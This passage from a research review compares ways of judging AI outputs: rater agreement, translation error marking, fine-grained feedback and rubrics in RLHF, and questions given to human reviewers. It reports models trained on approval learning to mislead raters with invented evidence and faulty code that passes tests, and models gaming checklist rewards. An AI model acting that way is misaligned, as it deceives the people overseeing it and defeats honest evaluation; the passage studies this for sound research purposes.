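Raters may also disagree because they understand the source differently. This is a particular problem for AI-written medical notes, whose source is often a recording of the appointment. *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) therefore had a clinician listen to each recording and list every fact in it, such as "headache", with "1 day" beneath it. Three clinicians then used the lists to evaluate 20 AI-written notes without hearing the recordings. They marked each statement in a note as correct or incorrect, and each fact on the list as present in or absent from the note.

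The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The last column comes from an earlier study in which the raters listened to the recordings and had no checklist.

| Judgment | Individual marks, with checklist | Totals, with checklist | Totals, without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fact in the note? | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
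| Is the statement correct? | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The earlier study used different consultations and a different number of raters, so the improvement in the totals is only suggestive. It is more revealing to compare the totals with the individual marks from the same clinicians. They agreed almost perfectly on how many facts each note contained, but less well on which ones. A rater who thinks the headache is missing and another who thinks the allergy is missing will both record one omission. (Alpha treats totals as numbers and individual marks as categories, so the size of the gap is approximate.)

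After finishing, the clinicians listened to the recordings and corrected their marks on the notes' statements. On average, each changed about 35 of 904 marks, or 4%. About 30 of the 35 went from "incorrect" to "correct", typically because the checklist had left out a detail that the AI had rightly included. Raters who use the same incomplete checklist will tend to reject the same correct statements, which raises their agreement.

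The lists also take a long time to write. A clinician needed about an hour to write one for a ten-minute consultation, with 56 items on average, although raters can reuse the list for any number of notes.

### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have compared overall scores with a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each error. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators highlight the errors in each passage and give each one a type and a severity. Most major errors add 5 points to the passage's score, most minor ones add 1, and minor punctuation errors add 0.1, so a lower score is better.

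This changed the rankings considerably. In an earlier evaluation based on overall scores, one of three human translations from English to German ranked last of ten entries. MQM put all three at the top. But when other professional translators gave the passages a single score from 0 to 6, they also put the human translations at the top and ranked the machine systems in nearly the same order as MQM did. Using professional raters therefore seems to explain most of the change.

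*MQM-APE* (2024) cites that study's agreement between raters as 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, and describes this as significantly better than agreement on overall scores. Raters still disagreed a lot. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports kappas between 0.21 and 0.54 for passages in several language pairs.

Different groups of raters can also find very different numbers of errors. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), experienced MQM raters marked translations that another team had already marked. They found 0.53 errors per passage, while the earlier team had found 3.37. Yet for about 95% of pairs of systems, the two teams' scores agreed on which system was better. Evidently, two teams can rank systems almost identically even when one misses most of the errors or the other marks a lot of correct text as wrong. The matching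 rankings of the long summaries are therefore weak evidence that either method found the errors.

Kocmi and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, in which raters mark errors and their severity but not their type, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words.

| | Errors plus overall score | MQM |
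|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two teams' scores | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 76% |
| Damaged passages that scored worse than the originals | 86% | 78% |
| Median time per passage | 29 s | 38 s |

Raters agreed more with the simpler method but marked fewer of the planted errors. But their overall scores reflected the errors more often than MQM scores did, so they must have noticed some without marking them. The agreement figures are not entirely comparable, because the two MQM teams used different software and saw the translations in a different order.

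Even professional raters miss errors the first time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed existing error marks without being told where they came from. When the marks were their own, they deleted about a tenth and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German.

After this second pass, separate groups of raters agreed more closely, and the number of marked errors also rose. We would expect both if raters had been overlooking different errors at random. But the researchers had no answer key, and relied on the higher agreement as evidence that the changes were improvements. They also planted false error marks, and on average raters left 13% of these unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. Raters who start from the same marks could therefore agree partly because they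 have accepted the same mistakes.

### Newer comparisons with human raters

The closest recent test only partly supports the older results. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers that doctors and two AI models had written to patients' questions. Each physician rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, so differences between raters can't explain the results as easily as they could for the long summaries. The table shows agreement measured by Randolph's kappa. For the last column, the researchers combined each answer's sentence ratings into one verdict.

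| What physicians judged | Whole answer | Individual sentences | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Splitting the judgment increased agreement on correctness but more than halved it on relevance. A rater can often check a fact from one sentence, but whether a sentence is relevant may depend on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks was low with every method, perhaps because raters can't point to a sentence when the problem is a missing warning.

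Even the gain on correctness may be due in large part to the lack of errors. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess choose every option equally often, so it is high whenever almost everything gets the same mark. Two raters who independently marked a random 97% of answers correct would get a kappa of 0.88, the same as the kappa for the physicians' combined verdicts. The doctors' own answers did average 0.99 out of 1 for correctness when physicians rated them by sentence, compared with 0.78 when they rated each answer as a whole.

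Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer ratings unfairly penalised the doctors for writing shorter answers. Physicians may also have noticed problems in the whole answers that they missed in the separate sentences. The agreement figures can't show which explanation is right without an independent answer key.

Physicians took 460 seconds on average to rate six sentences of an answer, compared with 239 to rate the whole answer, and they were no more confident in their ratings. Rating a sample of only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer and kept the same level of agreement as rating six.

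Several papers from 2026 report agreement without comparing split and whole judgments of the same AI outputs. Experts can still disagree when they judge small pieces. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts who judged claims one at a time reached alphas of 0.53 and 0.49, below the minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 the researchers had set in advance.

Agreement on broader ratings varies even more. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports agreement close to zero on the fluency, naturalness and coherence of 12 practice conversations with a simulated patient. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports agreement of at least 0.93 on several qualities of AI-written legal text, but most items got the same mark. *ICLE++* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.755 for the overall quality of student essays and more than 0.6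 for each separate trait, so a whole-text rating can be fairly consistent.

*ragR* (2026) gives a small example of how little agreement can reveal about whether raters find errors. Two people checked whether a source supported each of 30 statements, and they disagreed about only one. One rater had marked every statement as supported, which made kappa zero. If the other rater's only objection was right, that rater caught the sole error and the first missed it, despite their 97% agreement.

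### Checklists for automated judges

Developers also use language models to rate AI outputs. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced overall ratings with lists of yes/no questions and scored each text by its share of "yes" answers. This increased agreement among 12 models by 0.45 on average. On a set of summaries, the largest open models agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.67, but the smallest reached only 0.24.

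The judges' correlation with human ratings improved less consistently. On the same summaries, GPT-4o's rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Three people who used the checklist to judge relevance reached a kappa of 0.53, but they did not rate the summaries without it for comparison.

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether checklists help automated judges match human verdicts. Eight models judged each response repeatedly, and the researchers applied a checklist only when a model's verdicts varied. This selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when models chose the better of two responses, but in none when they scored a single response. No checklist type was best for every model. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the effects may now be different.

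Many of the checklist items that did not improve the match with human scores still resembled criteria that people had written for the same tasks. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the human scores may have been inconsistent, in which case a judge could apply the right criteria and still appear wrong.

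## Does asking specific questions improve the feedback that trains AI models?

Most chatbots learn partly from people's judgments, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare outputs written for the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score, *r*. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer output A to output B is

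1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

so if A's score is one point higher, the chance is about 73%.

Choosing between two outputs is a form of endorsement, because the rater backs one as a whole without naming a fault in either. Suppose the supply contract sets a notice period of 60 days, but two summaries both say 30. If the rater picks the better written one, the reward model learns to prefer better prose, but gets no signal that both summaries misstate clause 9. If instead the clumsier summary had the correct period, a rater who didn't open the contract might still pick the polished one, and training would then favour polish over accuracy. According to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison combines every criterion into one verdict and hides which parts of a response are wrong.

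Training also makes raters' shared biases matter more than their random mistakes, which largely cancel out over thousands of choices. If most raters trust a confident tone, for example, the main model earns a higher reward by sounding confident.

### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computing or engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests for it. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

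For the stories, one reward model had learned from general chatbot preferences and another from ratings of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, the model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because the students had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts and the catch rate, which covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

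| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Catch rate, before | Catch rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Stories, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

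Approval rose, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. In the second setup, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not stopped trying. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more coherently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs often passed all the tests the students wrote.

In December 2025, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training could explain much of the result. The code cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have known the answer, and the reward model saw no story at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one setup and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the tests with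 human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The human results still show that raters can miss most wrong answers when a model gives persuasive arguments for them, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. A reward model that has never seen the story can only reward an answer for sounding right, like a reviewer who never opens the contract. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading, since a model they trained on the true answers misled raters far less often.

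Raters in these experiments judged each output as a whole by saying how confident they were that it was correct. Wen and colleagues did not test more specific questions, though they suggested that someone should.

### Sparrow: one rule at a time

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had already tried specific questions with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two rating tasks. In the first, a rater saw one of Sparrow's rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to get the chatbot to break it. The rater then said whether Sparrow had broken the rule. DeepMind trained a reward model to predict these answers for each rule.

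In the second task, raters answered other questions before choosing the best of several replies. Before seeing the replies, they said whether the chatbot should search the web. For each reply that came with a quotation from a web page, they said whether the reply was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. For each reply without a quotation, they said whether facts from the internet could support it. A second reward model learned from the raters' choices, and predicted them better when it was also trained to predict the answers about plausibility and support.

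Raters judged 78% of the finished Sparrow's replies with evidence to be both plausible and supported. An earlier version, which always searched and was guided only by written instructions, scored 61%. Using the reward models to pick the best of eight candidate replies raised the untrained chatbot's rate to 71%, so training added about seven points. But no version of Sparrow learned from preferences without the extra questions, so we can't tell from these figures how much the questions contributed. "Supported" means only that the quotation convinced the rater. When some of the researchers checked ordinary conversations against outside sources, they rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

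There is better evidence for the rule questions. When DeepMind trained the chatbot on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more but could get it to break the rules more often. Adding the reward for following rules reduced the violations, and the finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. A rater choosing the most helpful reply may not notice that it contains financial advice, and many of the raters who gave preferences had never done the rule task.

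Glaese and colleagues also compared specific rules with one general rule against harmful statements. In 1,078 conversations, raters tried to make the chatbot break either a specific rule or the general one. Those given a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it, even though the instructions for the general task listed all the specific rules as examples. This resembles the chemotherapy result, where an instruction worked better as an item in the list.

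When other raters then judged the conversations, they agreed more about whether any specific rule had been broken (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether the general rule had been (0.37). The first figure combines answers to many questions about each conversation, so it also took more work to produce.

An automated classifier that considered each rule separately was also better at detecting violations. It correctly identified which of two conversations broke a rule 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier that gave one overall verdict. But both classifiers learned from raters' answers to the specific questions, so the difference comes from how they were trained and how they used those answers, rather than from asking people better questions.

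The specific rules also missed some harms, which appeared in at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule.

### Marking errors in parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. The same group of workers gave both kinds on long answers to factual questions, with the relevant source passages available. For specific feedback, they marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and statements that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and noted any missing information. For preferences, they compared four answers in pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question.

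Each type of error had its own reward model, and the main model's reward was a weighted sum of their scores. In human evaluations, the model trained this way made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were also more complete in 19.5% of 200 comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than they were before training.

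The advantage nearly disappeared when the workers compared overall quality. They preferred the model trained on specific feedback in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%, or about 61 answers to 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Specific feedback reduced the errors workers had been asked to mark but did not clearly produce answers they liked better. The reduction in errors matters more for a manager relying on a notice period.

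Part of the gain may come from feedback that shows where an error is. In a separate experiment on offensive language, Wu and colleagues used an automated scorer in two ways. Training reduced a measure of toxicity from 0.19 to 0.13 when the scorer rated whole outputs, and to 0.08 when it rated each sentence as the model wrote it. The sentence-level feedback was easier to learn from, even though it came from the same scorer.

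The preference reward model was also inaccurate. It predicted the workers' choices correctly only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reward model for missing information correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 71% of the time. Completeness may be easier to predict than overall quality, but a reward model that is barely more accurate than guessing gives the main model a poor training signal.

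Separating the errors also means that the developer has to decide how much each one counts in every answer, a trade-off that raters make privately when they state a preference. When Wu and colleagues gave less weight to relevance, answers became longer. The share of sentences that passed the automated factual check rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of phrases that passed the relevance check fell from 64% to 43%.

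### The effect of an assertive tone

Asking about a particular type of error does not stop raters from judging by tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored AI outputs from 1 to 5, and another answered yes/no questions about ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the user's request had much less effect. These results may understate how much people care about accuracy, because crowdworkers also decided which outputs contained these errors, and a second experiment showed that they missed most of them.

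For that experiment, Hosking and colleagues told AI models to answer in different styles, such as cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again answered yes/no questions about errors, without seeing the style instructions. The researchers also checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group reported an error, excluding refusals.

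| Style | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Assertive outputs contained the most factual errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught at most about 9% of the factual errors in assertive outputs, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked no more than about 60 outputs in each style, but the pattern is the same for both types of error. Crowdworkers also overlooked repetition in assertive outputs. Tone had no significant effect on how often they reported contradictions, irrelevant content or bad formatting.

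Lack of time probably explains some of this. Crowdworkers were supposed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the fee and the typical hourly earnings imply that they spent less than three minutes on each pair of outputs. Yet they could tell without searching whether an output had misstated the request, because the request was on the screen.

Crowdworkers' first impressions from one question may also have affected their answers to others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say that it was factually wrong and contradicted itself, even though neither depends on the request.

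A rater can answer "Is the response factually incorrect?" from a general impression, much like an endorsement prompt, because it asks about a type of error rather than a particular fact. "What notice period does clause 9 give?" is harder to answer that way because the rater needs a number, which a confident tone doesn't provide, though they could copy it from the summary. These results are therefore strong evidence against questions about error types, but weaker evidence against questions about particular facts, which the crowdworkers were never asked. Of Sparrow's questions, "Is the response plausible?" seems the most vulnerable to the same bias. For the question about support, raters at least had a short quotation to compare with the reply.

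Preference ratings carry the bias into training. Outputs that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere models trained on preference scores by another method. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

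### Written rubrics

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced the rater's choice with a rubric, a list of criteria for answering one particular request. A grader checks an output against the criteria and the results determine the reward. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

(sum of *w*ⱼ × *c*ⱼ) / (sum of *w*ⱼ)

In most of this work, AI models both write and grade the items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a model a medical or scientific question with a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, the rubric required the answer to recommend a dose of about 150 milliequivalents. An equivalent criterion for the supply contract would be "The summary states that the notice period is 60 days."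 The grader does not have to open the contract, because whoever wrote the criterion has already looked up the notice period.

To test the method, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical conversations with different rewards. Each time, the AI judge GPT-4o-mini set the reward by scoring answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how the trained models did on HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria written by doctors.

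| What guided the judge's score | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer, and the judge saw only the rubric. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and using both added about 4 more. The form of the request and the information behind it therefore helped by similar amounts. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the best AI-written ones, at 34.8%.

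A more capable model wrote the rubrics in the table, so some of the gain could have come from its knowledge. But in a separate comparison without reference answers, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the rubrics and acted as the judge, and the resulting score was 32.7%, so a more capable writer was evidently not necessary. The rubrics may still have had an advantage because HealthBench itself uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. On multiple-choice science questions, where the test format gave rubrics no such advantage, the relative improvement over plain ratings was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

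Gunjal and colleagues found that having the judge give one overall score with the rubric in view generally worked better than having it judge each item separately and adding up the verdicts. A fixed list of general items, such as whether the response contained correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. For this judge, naming what to look for mattered more than requiring a separate answer about it. This may not hold for people, since a tired rater can ignore a list that an AI judge will process every time.

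### Rubrics compared with preference-trained reward models

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with AI ratings but not with reward models trained on preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) made both comparisons. For each of 130,000 instructions, a large model wrote yes/no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?", then graded pairs of responses on every question. Short programs also checked items that software can verify, such as whether a certain word appears. The researchers trained a smaller model to favour the response with the higher total score.

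The table compares this with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same large model giving an overall score without a checklist. The first two tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's responses to those of another model.

| Source of the training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
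|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Large model, overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large model, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved every result, while each reward model made at least one worse. But Skywork did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, where instructions are more general, so the paper's title is too broad. Reward models trained on preferences still seem useful for producing responses people will like, and checklists for meeting stated requirements. Checklists also identified the safer of two responses only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork.

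The last two rows are the best evidence about the form of the question, because the same model did the grading in both. The checklist raised all four scores by 3.6 to 8 points. Some of that gain came from extra information, since the model that wrote the checklists was given several attempts at each instruction and listed ways they could fail. When that model was given only the instruction, the InFoBench score stayed at 84.3 but the FollowBench score fell to 72.8, about halfway back to the result without a checklist. The short programs also helped on FollowBench, where the score fell to 73.8 without them.

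Models can exploit a checklist too. In early trials, some learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response, which apparently satisfied the items. The researchers added an item to every list asking whether the response directly addressed the request. It can be harder to get a "yes" to a narrow question with a pleasing style, but training will still push the model toward the easiest way to get one.

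### Rubrics in 2026

Researchers have since extended rubrics to more kinds of training. *RUBAS* (2026) applies them to the safety of AI agents, scoring the whole series of actions an agent takes. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

In some projects, people still write the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) used requests that each had about seven yes/no criteria selected by experts, and an AI judge scored the responses. The gains were modest. The average score during training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell over the next two. In a separate test, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

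AI models can also write rubrics with bad criteria. *C2* (2026) trained judges on comparisons with both helpful and misleading rubrics. A judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) then picked the preferred response 78.5% of the time on average. A judge without this training did as well using rubrics from a model four times as large. Better judges can therefore make up for weaker rubrics, so it is hard to credit a gain to the rubric alone unless the judge stays the same.

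Many rubric systems still depend on preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another judges with it, and both earn rewards when the judge picks the response that the preference data marks as better. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) revises or discards a rubric if it does not reproduce the original preference. This check screens out some of the mistakes the AI makes in writing rubrics, but it leaves any mistake in the preference in place. If a rater chose a confident summary with the wrong notice period over a hesitant one with the right period, a rubric that correctly asked for 60 days could fail the check.

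## Do verification questions help reviewers find errors in AI answers?

In the closest direct test, *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers in the UK to decide whether an AI's answers were right, and gave half of them specific questions to look into. The questions made no difference overall, and people who had them did slightly worse in the first part of the experiment.

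Over several weeks, each freelancer worked through 48 items on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every item had two possible answers. The freelancers first said how likely they thought each answer was. Then they read an answer, with reasoning, from a 2023 version of the AI model GPT-4, and gave new probabilities. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always (the true figure was 75%). Finally, they researched the item online for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, and gave their probabilities again. The researchers counted a response as correct if it gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

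The group with questions saw a list that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One multiple-choice item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed by one word, *klaku* in A and *krixa* in B. GPT-4 chose A, with the explanation that *krixa* means "scream". The table paraphrases the six questions GPT-4 wrote for this item. The last column comes from comparing the two options.

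| Question | Priority, according to GPT-4 | Could the answer help decide between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does *klaku* mean? | High | Yes |
| What exactly does *krixa* mean? | High | Yes |
| Do the opening words mean "At the funeral, I"? | Medium | No, both options contain them |
| Do the words around the verb mean "can only"? | Medium | No, both options contain them |
| Is there a better translation than either option? | Low | No |
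| Could nuances or idioms affect the translation? | Low | Perhaps |

Experts judged that only about 40% of all the questions, and half of the high-priority ones, were likely to steer a non-expert's research in a useful direction. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, they found at least one of the six questions useful, but often fewer than three.

The experiment ran in two waves. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the questions had no effect.

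| Freelancers | Accuracy with questions | Accuracy without questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The evidence of harm in the first wave is weak because the researchers split the results by wave only in an exploratory analysis. They had also changed the instructions and pay for the second wave, in which freelancers earned $15 for each correct answer. But one of their planned analyses of all the freelancers also suggests harm. Confidence in the correct answers rose slightly less in the group with questions, and this was also true of the research stage alone.

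Individual scores varied so little that a true overall benefit of more than about one percentage point is unlikely for these items. The benefit could be larger on the quarter of items that GPT-4 got wrong, but accuracy on those items did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Both groups moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers by the same amount, but the group with questions moved slightly less towards its right answers. After roughly 16 hours of research per person, neither group beat the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

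### Why the questions may have failed

The freelancers could ignore the questions. They were told to follow any that seemed useful, and they didn't have to write down what *klaku* or *krixa* meant. Both groups finished by giving a probability for each option, which amounts to rating how strongly they endorsed GPT-4's answer. The experiment therefore tested offering people questions, which failed, as did emailing reminders to peer reviewers. It did not test a screen that requires an answer to each question and compares it with what the AI wrote.

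The quality of the questions was another problem. GPT-4 gave the third question on the Lojban list only medium priority because it seemed confident about that part of its answer. A model that fails to detect its own error may give low priority to the question that would expose it, or leave that question out. Newer models would probably write better questions, but their mistakes also tend to be harder to find.

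Recchia and colleagues' leading explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, even in the second wave, when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers suspect that finding support for any claim in GPT-4's reasoning made people more confident in its conclusion.

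Specific questions can make this worse. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. A reviewer who confirms that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" has found a reason to trust GPT-4, but those words have no bearing on the choice between A and B. A reviewer could also confirm the parties, date and governing law in a contract summary and feel reassured about its notice period. A useful question has a correct answer that depends on whether the AI is right. If the summary gives a notice period of 30 days, "What notice period does clause 9 give?" is useful because the answer is 30 days only if the summary is correct.

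The contract reviewer also has an easier task, because the answer is in one clause of a document on the screen. The freelancers had to find and understand sources in fields they didn't know. Their results are good evidence that a list of optional, AI-written questions does little for people in that position, but much weaker evidence about a required question when the reviewer knows where to look for the answer.

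### Evidence without a verdict

The information shown with a question may matter as much as the question itself. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) kept the question the same and varied the help reviewers received. Online workers judged whether individual sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies to users were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Nine groups of workers saw different parts of this work, and a tenth saw none of it.

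The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, leaving many for people to correct. The table shows how often individual workers were right in three of the groups. The figure marked "about" is not stated in the paper and is calculated from the others in its row.

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker's verdict right | Fact-checker's verdict wrong |
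|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for workers without help, but its appendix and the split by verdict both support 67.3%.)

The last row is a clear case of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been better. Workers who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was right, but much worse than people who had no help when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed.

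Quotations alone helped the workers when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when the fact-checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The workers had to draw their own conclusion, as they would when answering an open-answer question. The equivalent for the contract would be to show the reviewer clause 9 and let them work out the notice period. This would still fail if the AI picked the wrong clause.

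The evidence that seeing a wrong verdict with its reasoning lowers accuracy (*p* < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that quotations improve it overall (*p* = 0.023). Quotations were also the only one of nine kinds of help to produce a significant improvement. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 20% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for quotations.

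The gain also disappeared as workers became more experienced. In a later round with the same pool of workers, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Workers without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, slightly more than the earlier group with quotations. Showing workers the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The quotations may have made up for search skills that workers later acquired. An organisation that tests a review screen on new staff could therefore overestimate how much it will help them six months later.

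Bonuses for accuracy did not fix over-reliance on the fact-checker. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided workers when the fact-checker was wrong.

People were still useful on the hard sentences. The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when a majority vote of people with quotations replaced its verdicts on the sentences where it was not confident. In the later round, the same procedure reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with quotations, so almost all of the benefit in that round came from choosing which sentences to ask people about.

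### Arguments for both answers

Another way to avoid steering the reviewer is to present the case for each possible answer. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older chatbot. Half first read the chatbot's argument for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments produced no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, they did help when the chatbot's own answer was wrong.

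One of the Google DeepMind groups received similar help, with one AI output containing arguments that the sentence was accurate and another containing arguments that it was not. This avoided over-reliance, but the group's accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people with no help. The text was twice as long as in any other version, so many workers may have skipped it. The fact-checker also had not been trained to argue both sides.

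The instructions in the GPT-3.5 experiment suggested testing the chatbot by asking about individual facts, then resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. People reached the right answer in 72 cases where the chatbot had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, people had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together information from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the chatbot simply supported the right answer this time.

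Cross-examination works on a model that is unsure or inconsistent, but it would not expose an AI that had misread clause 9 and answered "30 days" every time. People had no outside sources to check the chatbot against, and even with this advice they were less accurate than it was, at 71% compared with 75%.

### Sub-questions

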